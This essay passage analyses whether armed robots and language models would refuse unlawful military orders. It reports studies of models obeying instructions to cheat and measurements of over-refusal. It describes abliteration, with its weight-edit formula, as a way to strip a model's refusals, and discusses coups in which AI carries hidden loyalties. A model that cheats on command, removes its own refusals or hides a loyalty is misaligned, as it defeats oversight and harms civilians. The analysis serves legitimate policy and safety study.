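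The robot also has to detect when its superior may be lying, without treating every surprising order as a lie. A soldier judges this from experience with the officer and from the faces of the others in the squad. A machine might have better evidence, because it could compare the order with drone footage or find that the officer's last three reports were false. Arkin's governor could not do this in 2009, but a modern language model could do some of it if the army gave it access to the records.

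A model that can judge facts may still defer too readily to whoever makes the rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) gives examples of models that refused to help people get around rules whose moral authority had been undermined. In one, a new law made it a crime to leave water in the desert for refugees who might otherwise die of thirst. A volunteer who left water there asked how to disable the tracker on a truck, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini Thinking refused. The model had some reason to refuse, since it couldn't check the story and a thief might ask the same question. But a soldier who disobeys a criminal order also breaks a rule made by someone in authority, so a model that learned to refuse to help rule-breakers might side with the commander.

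### Orders to cheat

The clearest comparison of human and machine obedience comes from a 2025 Nature study by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. It reports 13 experiments, some using dice, on whether people and AI systems would cheat for somebody else.

The basic task was to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Each report paid one cent per point, so an honest person would earn about 35 cents and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent who would report on their behalf. Another 975 people served as agents, and the researchers gave the same kind of instructions to GPT-4. Some of the instructions were to cheat as much as possible. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted, so refusing cost them money.

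A second version used taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, and were supposed to pay 35% of it to the Red Cross. The agent decided how much income to declare. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, gives the rates at which agents carried out instructions to cheat fully:

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
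|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

The machines were still far more obedient when the researchers gave them the instructions written for humans and gave human agents the instructions written for machines, so the difference did not come from how people wrote to each. Other models behaved similarly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%.

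Köbis and colleagues then tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity helped somewhat. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting in that task and came at the end of the user's instructions. This is discouraging for weapons, because designers would have to foresee each crime, and because the commander writes the user's instructions.

These experiments support Sandvik and Lohne's suspicion that machines would obey orders that people would refuse. But the stakes were a few cents, the models are now old, and more than a third of the human agents cheated on the die rolls when told to. Both people and models might refuse to kill far more often than they refused to lie about dice, because killing is so much worse.

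In the experiments, people could also get a machine to cheat without ordering it to. When participants reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a two. About half were honest when they chose examples for it to learn from, and about 15% were honest when they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

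De Melo and colleagues found that people became more cooperative when they programmed a machine in advance. This result and that of the dice experiments may both be right, because De Melo's participants were dealing with a group, whereas people who cheated in the dice experiments took money from researchers. For a robot sentry, the dial is the more worrying arrangement. An officer who turns it towards "maximise security" has given no unlawful order, so a machine built to detect and refuse unlawful orders would not refuse.

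### Orders to break the law of war

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested eight language models on requests much closer to the curfew order. The ICRC has identified 161 rules of customary law that bind armies even without a treaty, and the researchers wrote 322 prompts asking for violations of these rules. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most of the models refused more than 90% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o more than 98%.

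Two of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are the models that agreed to cheat at dice 98% of the time. So a model's obedience in one setting does little to predict its obedience in another. Their makers had probably put far more training into refusing to help with violence than into refusing to misreport dice rolls.

Mavi and colleagues also found that models were more vulnerable to complex prompts that used technical language or asked for computer code. This is a serious weakness for military use, because someone who wants a machine to kill civilians is more likely to send it coordinates and a software function to complete than to state that aim.

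A model may also suggest a war crime that nobody asked for. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. In some, the enemy was using human shields or had placed a military target next to a protected building, so a good tactical plan could be illegal, and the model had to identify this without being told. The most advanced commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but violation rates among small models approached 70%.

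The small models' results matter because a robot whose radio link is jammed can use only a model that fits on its own computer. Compressing models to fit such hardware made them much worse, as did removing information from the scenarios. Having models reason in writing before they answered reduced violations, but Li and colleagues still concluded that current models were not ready to act autonomously in high-stakes combat.

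*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests models on a series of decisions in a simulated conflict rather than on single requests, because real wars contain grey areas as well as clear prohibitions. A model could refuse every prompt that mentions a war crime and still commit one through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

Armies are already using language models, before better tests exist. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports that these models helped to identify and prioritise targets in Iran. It adds that AI companies largely set their own safety standards, and that the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decisions.

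### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users demand them, an approach they call law-following AI. Such an agent would be loyal to its user, but only within the law, and they think this matters most when the user is a government.

One advantage of the proposal is that the limits would come from law rather than from companies. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to a private supplier deciding what the military could do. Laws are public and come from legislatures and treaties, so a machine that enforced them would not be imposing its maker's preferences.

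But somebody still has to tell the machine what the law requires. Proportionality has no formula, and lawyers disagree about individual strikes. If the machine follows the army's own lawyers, it will carry out any attack they approve. If it assesses legality without them, the result depends on its training, so the company that trained it is back in control of which orders it refuses. The idea is most convincing for orders that no honest lawyer could defend, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

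*The Law-Following AI Framework* treats the refusals in Mavi and colleagues' test as encouraging evidence that current models could do this. But it calls them "fragile" because they may not hold up in long exchanges, under deliberate attempts to defeat them, or when the models work with little supervision.

### Refusing by mistake

Suppose soldiers are under fire from a farmhouse and call on an armed robot for help. The robot detects a child's bicycle by the door and refuses to shoot. If no child is inside, the refusal may get the soldiers killed. This risk is the main military objection to machines that can refuse, and it is a serious one, because a refusal that gets soldiers killed is no more humane than a wrongful shot.

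Language models do refuse many legitimate military requests. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a soldier might ask and that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers then put the questions to 31 public models. This table shows some of the results:

| Model | Answered | Refused |
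|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 26% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 47% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 60% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4% | 95% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 2% | 98% |

In the remaining cases, the models mostly gave evasive or blank replies. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary ones are unsuitable. The veterans also chose questions they expected models to refuse, so the rates would be lower for a soldier's everyday questions. The questions were requests for information, not orders to fire. Still, a model that won't discuss explosives could delay a medic or a bomb-disposal team when they have no time to spare.

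FitzGerald and colleagues also showed how an owner can remove refusals. They took one of their company's own models, which they had built on an open model from OpenAI, and used a technique called abliteration. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful prompts with its activity on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, r, that is associated with refusing. The technique then changes the model's weights, W, so that they contribute less along that direction. In its basic form, with r scaled to length 1, the new weights are:

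W′ = W − r rᵀ W

The method raised the share of the veterans' questions that the model answered from 3% to 69.5%, while its performance on other military tasks fell by only about 2% on average. The model still refused 29% of the questions, and the researchers recommend further training to reach "zero refusals". But anyone who has a model's weights can try the method. Armies can also wear down soldiers' reluctance through brutal training or propaganda, but they have to do it person by person and can't be sure it has worked.

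The veterans' questions were all meant to be legitimate, so a model that answered everything would get a perfect score, even if it would also help to plan a massacre. A fair test would measure both how often a model refuses lawful requests and how often it goes along with unlawful ones. Suppose an army gives its robots 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful and would each kill 20 civilians. The robots refuse 98% of the unlawful orders and 2% of the lawful ones. They save about 196 civilians, but they also refuse about 200 lawful orders. If one in 20 of those refusals leads to a soldier's death, ten soldiers die.

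On these invented numbers, the refusals save far more people than they kill. But the army loses its own soldiers to save people who are mostly strangers to it. An army that never gave an unlawful order would lose the ten soldiers and save nobody, so it would have a good reason to remove the machines' ability to refuse. An army that meant to kill civilians would also remove it. A law-abiding government might still keep it to guard against a rogue officer or a worse government later.

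Designers can reduce the risk that a robot's refusal will endanger the army's own soldiers. When there is time, the robot could ask a second officer instead of refusing. It could also have stricter rules for acts that are almost never lawful or urgent. For example, a ban on shooting people who have surrendered would rarely endanger the army's soldiers, provided the robot can recognise a surrender.

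## Crimes that leaders order

If an army's robots never refuse orders, how the army behaves depends entirely on the people who give those orders. Carpenter made an argument about those people in a May 2014 post for Duck of Minerva, written while she attended a United Nations meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Several supporters of the weapons had told the meeting that robots, unlike soldiers, would never commit rape. Carpenter thought this claim was mistaken, and that the same mistake was present throughout the case for robots as more humane soldiers.

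### Untrustworthy people in command

Her argument has four steps:

1. Supporters of military robots think that nobody can trust people to obey the law of war.
2. People will command the robots.
3. Robots will carry out orders at least as reliably as soldiers do.
4. Robots will therefore break the law of war whenever their commanders want them to.

Carpenter calls her opponents' position a "logical paradox" because "it is these untrustworthy humans who would be the principals". But the humans her opponents distrust are soldiers who may be frightened, exhausted or grieving, while the principals are mostly generals and ministers in safe offices. Someone can consistently distrust the soldiers and trust the ministers, just as a hospital may not trust a tired nurse to measure a dose but still trust the pharmacist who programmed the pump.

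The argument therefore also needs the premise that leaders order crimes often enough to outweigh the crimes soldiers commit on their own. Much of Carpenter's post is evidence for this historical claim. The third step is also uncertain, because designers can build machines that refuse some orders. Carpenter calls it only plausible that robots would almost always carry out unlawful orders.

### The claim that robots do not rape

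Heyns had made the same claim about rape a year earlier. Just after conceding that robots might torture civilians if "specifically programmed to do so", he wrote "Robots also do not rape", with no exception. He may have meant nothing by the difference, but it is hard to justify, because anyone who can programme a robot to torture a prisoner can also programme it to rape one.

Carpenter gives several examples of rape as state policy. During the Second World War, Japan forced Korean women into sexual slavery. When Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971, soldiers raped tens of thousands of women on the orders of the West Pakistani military. In Bosnia, commanders ordered men to rape and threatened them with castration and death. Lust and poor discipline can't explain the Bosnian example, because the commanders had to overcome their men's reluctance, which robots might not have had.

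Dara Kay Cohen, a political scientist at Harvard who studies wartime rape, told Carpenter that when a state uses sexual torture to interrogate and punish people, it makes no difference whether the torturer is human. She feared that a machine could inflict tortures that most people would find repugnant.

A reader commented under Carpenter's post that no government would spend a lot of money on a robot that could rape, because the whole world would be outraged and soldiers already commit the crime. This is a fair point about a machine built for the purpose, but a weaker one about a general-purpose robot that guards a prison and needs only new instructions. It also doesn't apply to other ordered crimes, such as shooting prisoners or bombing a market, because an ordinary armed robot already has the equipment for them.

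In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Sandvik and Lohne (2015) respond to a law professor who insisted to them that a war fought by robots would be a war without rape. They suspect that this claim helps to sell weapons, because campaigners fought for decades to have wartime rape taken seriously and manufacturers can now draw on the moral authority of that campaign. They may be right, but that would not make the claim false. Their more relevant objection is that the claim assumes machines will always work as intended.

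Supporters can still make the narrower claim that robots wouldn't rape on their own initiative. This is probably true, and it would matter a great deal if most soldiers who rape in war do so without orders.

### How often states are responsible

Carpenter relies on data that Cohen collected on 86 major civil wars between 1980 and 2009. In 67 of them (78%), state forces were reported to have committed rape. About 85% of those 67, or roughly 57, included reports of rape in detention. Carpenter thinks this implicates the state, since it runs the prisons. She also quotes *Wartime Sexual Violence* (Cohen, Hoover Green and Wood, 2013), which states that state forces were far more likely than rebels to appear in such reports.

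Other studies from around that time had broadly similar findings. *Sexual Violence in Armed Conflict* (Cohen and Nordås, 2014) covered 1989 to 2009 and found that reports of sexual violence named state militaries more often than rebel groups or militias. *Sexual Violence in African Conflicts, 1989–2009* (Cohen and Nordås, 2012) surveyed 236 armies, militias and rebel groups in 48 conflicts and found frequent reports against state armies, although most of the groups had none.

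Newer figures are more mixed. In *Continued Failure to End Wartime Sexual Violence*, Nordås and Nagel (2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that state forces were still frequent perpetrators, but that a growing number of insurgent groups were too. The latest figures come from the United Nations' *Conflict-Related Sexual Violence* (2026), the Secretary-General's annual report to the Security Council, which is summarized in UN Geneva's *Conflict-related sexual violence cases more than doubled in 2025, UN warns* (2026). The UN verified 9,788 cases in 2025, which it regards as a small part of the real number. It also lists 77 parties it considers responsible for patterns of sexual violence, 62 of them non-state. The UN added Russian and Israeli armed and security forces to the list this year.

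So only 15 of the 77 parties, about 19%, are state forces. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carpenter, because the list counts parties rather than victims, and the world has many more militias than armies. Suppose 20 armies and 200 militias are fighting, and half the armies and a quarter of the militias commit rape. The list would then have 10 armies and 50 militias, even though an army was twice as likely as a militia to be on it.

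A more serious problem is that none of these figures show who gave orders. A state's soldiers may rape because their commanders told them to, because their commanders didn't care, or despite their commanders' efforts to stop them. Elisabeth Wood, one of Cohen's co-authors, has long distinguished rape that commanders order from rape that they tolerate. A guard who rapes a prisoner because no officer will object is acting on his own initiative. A robot without that urge would not do it, so some of the 57 wars with rape in detention may count in favour of robots.

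Nordås (2026), in *Perpetrators of conflict-related sexual violence*, concludes that armed organisations and their internal dynamics predict who becomes a perpetrator better than individual motives do. This supports Carpenter's view that the state matters more than the rogue soldier. But organisations influence soldiers through lax officers and pressure from comrades as well as through orders, and robots might reduce the harm from the first two.

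The same research suggests an alternative to robots. Cohen and colleagues found that some armed groups can and do prohibit sexual violence, and they noted that commanders in effective control of their troops are legally liable for patterns of it that they fail or refuse to prevent. In *Wartime sexual violence*, Cohen and Wood (2025) describe the recognition that such violence varies so much as one of the field's most important advances. If human commanders who want to stop rape can often do so, an army doesn't need robots to stop it, and buying robots won't improve a government that doesn't want to stop it.

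### Counting both kinds of crime

A simple formula can combine own-initiative violations with ordered crimes. Consider 1,000 military operations. Let a be the number of own-initiative violations, u the number of unlawful orders, and r the share of those orders that the force refuses. Each order that the force obeys leads to one crime, so the total number of violations is:

a + u(1 − r)

Suppose soldiers commit six violations on their own initiative and refuse 30% of unlawful orders (a = 6, r = 0.3). Suppose robots commit two violations on their own initiative but refuse no unlawful orders (a = 2, r = 0). All the numbers in this comparison are invented.

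| Unlawful orders (u) | Violations by soldiers | Violations by robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | 22 |
| 50 | 41 | 52 |

Robots do better when there are few unlawful orders and worse when there are many. The totals are equal when the robots' advantage in own-initiative violations exactly offsets the soldiers' refusals:

u = (6 − 2) / (0.3 − 0) ≈ 13

The robots commit fewer violations overall than human soldiers if leaders give fewer than about 13 unlawful orders per 1,000 operations. Arkin and Carpenter could agree on every other number and still disagree about whether a typical government gives more or fewer than that.

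The break-even point depends partly on how often refusing an order prevents the crime, since somebody else may commit it, as happened at My Lai. If soldiers' refusals prevent only 10% of ordered crimes, the break-even point rises to 40 and robots look much better.

The case for robots is also stronger when an army tolerates abuse. If abuse is never punished, soldiers might commit 30 violations on their own initiative instead of six. If the robots still commit two, the break-even point is about 93. This is a weakness in Carpenter's argument, because a bad government makes soldiers' behaviour worse even when it orders no crimes.

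However, leaders may give more unlawful orders (a higher u) once they expect no refusals. Suppose a government with human soldiers gives five unlawful orders, and the total is 9.5 violations. If it switches to robots and gives 7.5 unlawful orders, the total is again 9.5, so a 50% increase in unlawful orders would cancel the whole benefit of switching. A leader who had held back mainly from fear of mutiny could easily exceed that increase.

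The formula also counts every violation equally, although a soldier who hits a prisoner does far less harm than a battalion that destroys a village. If an ordered crime is on average ten times as grave as one a soldier commits on his own initiative, the break-even point falls from about 13 unlawful orders to 1.3. Ordered crimes tend to be larger because a government can assign many people to them for months, while an angry soldier usually has to stop when an officer arrives or the anger passes. The gravity of ordered crimes therefore affects the answer more than most improvements an engineer could make to the robot.

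### Troops who would not fire

Governments also use armies against their own people. Human Rights Watch called autonomous weapons "perfect tools of repression for autocrats" in *Losing Humanity* (2012). Its *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) extended the warning to attacks on civilians in enemy countries. Its *Shaking the Foundations* raises the concern that an autocrat could use robots on protesters with a degree of violence that would make human forces rebel.

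A ruler might not have to use the robots. In its 2025 report, Human Rights Watch quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power if they used it "only sparingly to demonstrate its potency". People already stay at home for fear of the police. But protesters can at least hope that some human police will change sides, and they would have less reason to hope that robots would.

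Human Rights Watch gives little evidence in these passages that troops turn on their leaders, but there are several historical examples. In Petrograd in February 1917, soldiers of the Volinsky Regiment obeyed an order to fire on demonstrators and killed dozens of them. The next morning they refused to go out again, killed an officer and persuaded other regiments to join them, and the Tsar abdicated within days.

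In Manila in February 1986, huge crowds surrounded two military camps where officers had rebelled against President Ferdinand Marcos. According to the usual account, a marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, received repeated orders to shell one of the camps. He said he was still positioning his guns rather than openly refusing. Marcos left the country the next day.

In Beijing in May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The authorities arrested him, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison. His troops joined the attack under other commanders, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly far more.

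These cases show different things a ruler could gain from robots. The soldiers in Petrograd changed their minds overnight after seeing what they had done, whereas a robot would fire on the second day as it had on the first unless somebody changed its settings. Balbas protected the crowd by stalling, and a machine that stalled and lied about it would rightly fail any army's tests. But Xu's refusal seems to have saved few people, if any, because the government could replace him within days, which means it already had some of the obedience that people fear robots would give rulers.

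### When defections decide an uprising

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan examined 323 resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected. One likely reason is that soldiers find it harder to shoot at people who aren't shooting at them.

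If defections cause uprisings to succeed, robots that can't defect would make rulers safer. But soldiers also have good reason to abandon a government that is about to fall, so some of the defections in the data may have happened because a campaign was already winning. The Manila case could fit either explanation, since Balbas must have known that much of the army had already changed sides.

Defection doesn't always protect people, either. The sociologist Sharon Erickson Nepstad compared three uprisings of 2011 in *Mutiny and Nonviolence in the Arab Spring* (2013). Egypt's army let President Hosni Mubarak fall. Bahrain's forces stayed loyal and crushed the protests. In Syria, only some troops defected, and the country slid into a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. A robot army might have prevented that war by letting the government win quickly, but few of the protesters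 would have preferred that outcome.

Bahrain had recruited many of its security forces abroad and kept most of the country's Shia majority out of them. Rulers have long used foreign guards, privileged units and troops from distant provinces to reduce the share of orders that their forces refuse. In the formula, r may already be close to zero for a ruler with a hand-picked guard, so replacing that guard with robots would change little. Replacing a conscript army, whose soldiers have brothers and neighbours in the crowd, would eliminate many more refusals.

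### AI-enabled coups

A ruler who replaces most of an army with robots also needs fewer accomplices. If holding a capital takes 10,000 soldiers, the ruler has to trust 10,000 people. If robots do nine-tenths of the work, the ruler needs only 1,000 and can choose the most loyal.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They think that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

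- A head of state or a military leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone at an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty. For example, military robots could pass all the army's security tests and then carry out a coup after the army deploys them.
- A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use its skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody can stop them.

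The first of these is Carpenter's argument applied at home. Secret loyalties are a different danger, because the disloyal person is a designer and the government is among the victims. Even a general who didn't care about protesters would have a strong reason to worry about who had trained the robots. Testing might not reveal such a loyalty, since the robot would behave perfectly until the time came to act on it.

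The report is a forecast about systems more capable than the mostly remote-controlled ground robots in Ukraine, and there was no past AI-enabled coup to study. To hold power, a junta also needs people to run the ports, pay salaries and collect taxes, and those people can go on strike. Davidson and colleagues answer that AI could replace many of these workers too. That seems right in principle, but then when the danger arrives would depend on how much of the economy AI can run, as well as on the quality of its robots.

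"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single designer can control the whole army. A human army already has some of this protection, because its soldiers were not all raised by the same person.

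### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic trains its AI model Claude with a constitution, published in January 2026, that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The company wants Claude to refuse in the same way to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its reasoning is close to that of Davidson and colleagues. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and ordinary employees to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Replacing them with AI could remove that check, so Anthropic wants Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and that can refuse to help.

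The constitution also gives Claude some ways to judge legitimacy. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process such as an election or through fraud and coercion, whether courts and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly.

These tests work well for a general who cancels an election and arrests the judges, but they are harder to apply when each side has part of the law behind it. In September 1993 President Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament, and the constitutional court ruled that he had no right to do so. Parliament voted to remove him. Armed supporters of parliament then attacked the mayor's office and the television centre. On 4 October Yeltsin had tanks shell the parliament building, though officers hesitated before obeying. A model in the same position might have found good reasons to refuse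 both sides, and its refusal would have helped whichever side depended less on its help.

Anthropic also limits what a refusal may involve. Claude may decline to take part, as a conscientious objector does, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. By that standard, Claude could refuse to shoot the demonstrators in Petrograd but could not join the mutiny, and it could not pretend to still be positioning the guns in Manila. The restriction is sensible because a machine willing to mutiny for good reasons might also do so for bad ones. However, it would make a machine's refusal a weaker check than soldiers' refusals have sometimes been, because a ruler could switch off the objecting model and install a more obedient one.

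The constitution covers Claude's general-access models, so it doesn't settle how a specialised military version would behave. It also describes what Anthropic is trying to achieve, and training may fall short of that. Even if the training works, a defence ministry may object to the result. A government facing an armed uprising wouldn't want its weapons to deliberate about whether the uprising was justified. A Pentagon official raised a related worry in 2026, complaining of a "policy preference" built into Claude, although that dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

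### Three replies, and the governments they assume

A common reply to Carpenter is that soldiers are an unreliable defence against tyranny. Armies have overthrown many elected governments, and soldiers have carried out the kind of massacres people now fear from robots. If Chile's elected president had commanded a robot army in 1973, General Augusto Pinochet might have had no troops to overthrow him with.

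This reply assumes an elected government that obeys the law and has to fear its own officers. In such a country, robots that answered only to the lawful government could refuse a rogue colonel's order to burn a village, which would reduce u. But they would also increase the government's power over everyone else. If the next president wanted to stay in office after losing an election, the army could no longer refuse to help.

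Another reply is that engineers can build robots to refuse unlawful orders. The formula suggests that the robots wouldn't have to refuse very reliably. With 20 unlawful orders per 1,000 operations, robots that refused only 10% of them would commit 20 violations, the same number as the soldiers. Robots that refused 30%, as the soldiers do, would commit fewer violations than the soldiers at any value of u, because they would still commit fewer crimes on their own initiative.

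This reply assumes that a law-abiding government wants robots to refuse criminal orders as a precaution against its successors, and that it can stop later rulers from removing the refusals. An abusive government that controls the software would remove them. The reply is weakest for exported weapons, because the country that designs the refusals may have no control over the country that buys the robots.

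Defenders of robots can also point out that officials can examine a machine before it goes into service, whereas they cannot examine a recruit's conscience. A legislature could require that a robot never fire on unarmed people, and a court could order tests to see whether the robot complies. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it has had a formal review process since 1947.

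Heyns described these reviews as "internal introspection, not external inspection". States are trusted to conduct them in good faith and don't have to publish the results. The reviews also focus on the weapon, so a general-purpose robot with many lawful uses could pass and then receive a new target list or software update. To be useful against ordered crimes, a review would need to cover every later change, and the reviewers would need access to the robots in use.

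Above all, advance review depends on independent courts and a legislature that the ruler can't ignore. Leaders of a country that has both probably give few unlawful orders anyway. Where the courts obey the ruler, reviewers will approve whatever the ruler wants. Review could still help in a country gradually becoming less free, if the legislature acts early. The legislature could, for example, require several suppliers or forbid any one official to command more than a small part of the robot force.

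People who buy weapons can't know what kind of government will later control them. Suppose a country has to choose between the soldiers and the robots in the table. A law-abiding government would give one unlawful order per 1,000 operations, and an abusive one would give 50. Under the law-abiding government, the soldiers commit 6.7 violations and the robots 3. Under the abusive one, the soldiers commit 41 and the robots 52. The robots have the lower expected total if the chance of an abusive government is below about 25%. If ordered crimes are ten times as serious as the others, that chance has to be below 1% for the robots to be the better choice.

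Few countries could be that confident about the next thirty years. They could still buy robots that would be little use to a future ruler against a crowd, such as guns that shoot down missiles at sea or robots that only clear mines. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that police must never use fully autonomous weapons with lethal force against people at an assembly. A ruler who had decided to shoot protesters would ignore that rule. But if the country had obeyed it until then, the ruler would have no robots trained for the job and would have to ask humans to do it.

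## Whether something without motives can be trusted

Suppose two enemy soldiers get lost and walk up to different checkpoints. Both are in uniform with rifles slung across their backs, and neither has surrendered, so the law of war allows a sentry to shoot them. A soldier at one checkpoint shoots and kills the first man, and a robot at the other does the same to the second. Several philosophers still think the killings differ, or that people could trust only the human sentry, because the soldier had his own reasons for firing and the robot did not.

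### Trust and reliance

In 1986 the philosopher Annette Baier proposed a way to tell trust from reliance. Someone whose alarm clock fails to ring is only disappointed, but someone whose friend knowingly breaks a promise to wake them is betrayed. Baier thought that people who trust a friend count on the friend's goodwill toward them, whereas they can rely on someone who acts from selfishness or habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes her theory as influential but lists several objections to it.

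On Baier's account, nobody can trust the robot sentry, because it has no goodwill. The troops asleep behind the two checkpoints can still rely on both sentries, and an advantage of not being able to trust the robot is that it can't betray them. The human sentry could, perhaps by taking money to let the enemy through.

The farmer may not be able to trust the soldier in Baier's sense either, since the soldier is a foreigner who has never met him. One objection to her theory is that people often trust strangers without assuming any goodwill. Some philosophers reply that a person who trusts a stranger presumes moral integrity instead, such as a commitment to common decency. This account fits a checkpoint better, but it still seems to exclude the robot, unless a rule the army can edit counts as a commitment.

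Other theories are easier for a machine to satisfy. According to risk-assessment theories, trusting someone means thinking that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their motives. Critics object that this treats trusting a friend as no different from relying on a clock. The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that trustworthy people look after others' interests because they want to keep the relationship going. But a soldier who protects villagers only because complaints would delay his promotion might stop protecting them in his last week there. Motives matter to the farmer partly because they affect how long good behaviour will last.

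Armies often use the word "trust" for what Baier called reliance. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines trust in AI as having expectations of its behaviour "without reference to intentionality or morality". It adds that commanders must trust the purpose for which people use the AI, which is trust in people. If the robot shot the farmer's son, the farmer could reasonably feel betrayed by the army that had promised a safe road, but hardly by the robot.

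Reliance may be a better attitude towards a weapon than trust. An army should monitor and restrict its robots, and someone who constantly monitors and restricts another person does not trust that person much. Difficulties arise when the army can't monitor and restrict its robots.

### Knowing what and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks argue that soldiers can rely on ordinary equipment if they judge it predictable, but that an autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. They think soldiers would need the deeper kind of trust they have in each other, which depends on understanding values, beliefs and dispositions.

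In the slides for their talk *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, the same two researchers call these thin and thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why, which helps to predict what it will do in unfamiliar ones. Soldiers need thick trust in each other because training can't cover everything that happens in battle. If a soldier knows that her comrade hates risking civilians' lives, she can guess what he will do when a school bus stops between them and the enemy, even if they have never practised for it.

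Roff and Danks consider machines that can adapt to new situations and make their own plans. Such a machine is too unpredictable for thin trust. Thick trust is difficult too, because the machine has no human beliefs or desires, and soldiers are unlikely to know what it has instead. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

Planning makes testing harder because each additional decision multiplies the possible courses of action. A robot that can only fire or hold fire has two options, and testers can observe both. A robot that makes ten decisions in a row, with three options each time, has 3¹⁰ or 59,049 possible courses of action. But a machine's results can be predictable even when its steps aren't. A strong chess program will predictably beat a beginner, even though nobody can foresee its every move. The farmer needs to know that the robot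 won't shoot him, not which way it will turn. So autonomy does not always reduce the kind of predictability that matters, though it makes that predictability harder to establish.

Roff and Danks suggest three remedies, and think that an army may need all of them:

- A specialist handler works with each machine, as handlers do with military dogs.
- The machine trains with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions.
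- The army changes how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands the machines and their uses.

These measures would help the unit more than the farmer, who never meets the handler and wasn't at boot camp. A software update could also make months of shared training out of date.

In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing what it will count as hostile. He says people need to know what a system prioritises to trust it in a surprising situation. A simple robot's firing threshold provides some of this information, and the army may know less about why a soldier fired. A language model and a soldier may both give incomplete accounts of their reasons, but the soldier's comrades have usually had months to find out what he is like.

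### Killing for the right reasons

As Simpson explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think it would be wrong to use autonomous weapons even if the weapons could make moral decisions as well as people do. They argue that machines can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death. On the views they find most plausible, an agent needs something like beliefs and desires to act for a reason, and these probably require consciousness.

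To show why reasons matter, they imagine a racist who joins an army because he wants to kill members of a particular ethnic group. He shoots only lawful targets and never breaks a rule, but most people would still be uneasy about sending him to war. They also compare the robot to a sociopath, who may follow moral rules without being able to appreciate the reasons for them. But they accept that their objection might be outweighed if robots made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

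In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom support the argument, acknowledge that it "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with robots.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, goes further. He argues that machines incapable of acting for wrong reasons are preferable to ordinary troops, even if those troops are likely to act for the right ones. Whether he is correct seems to depend on how bad wrong reasons are. Suppose that soldiers kill for a good reason 80% of the time and from hatred 20% of the time. Give a killing without any reason a score of 0, a killing for a good reason a score of 1, and a killing from hatred a score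 of −w. The average score for soldiers is:

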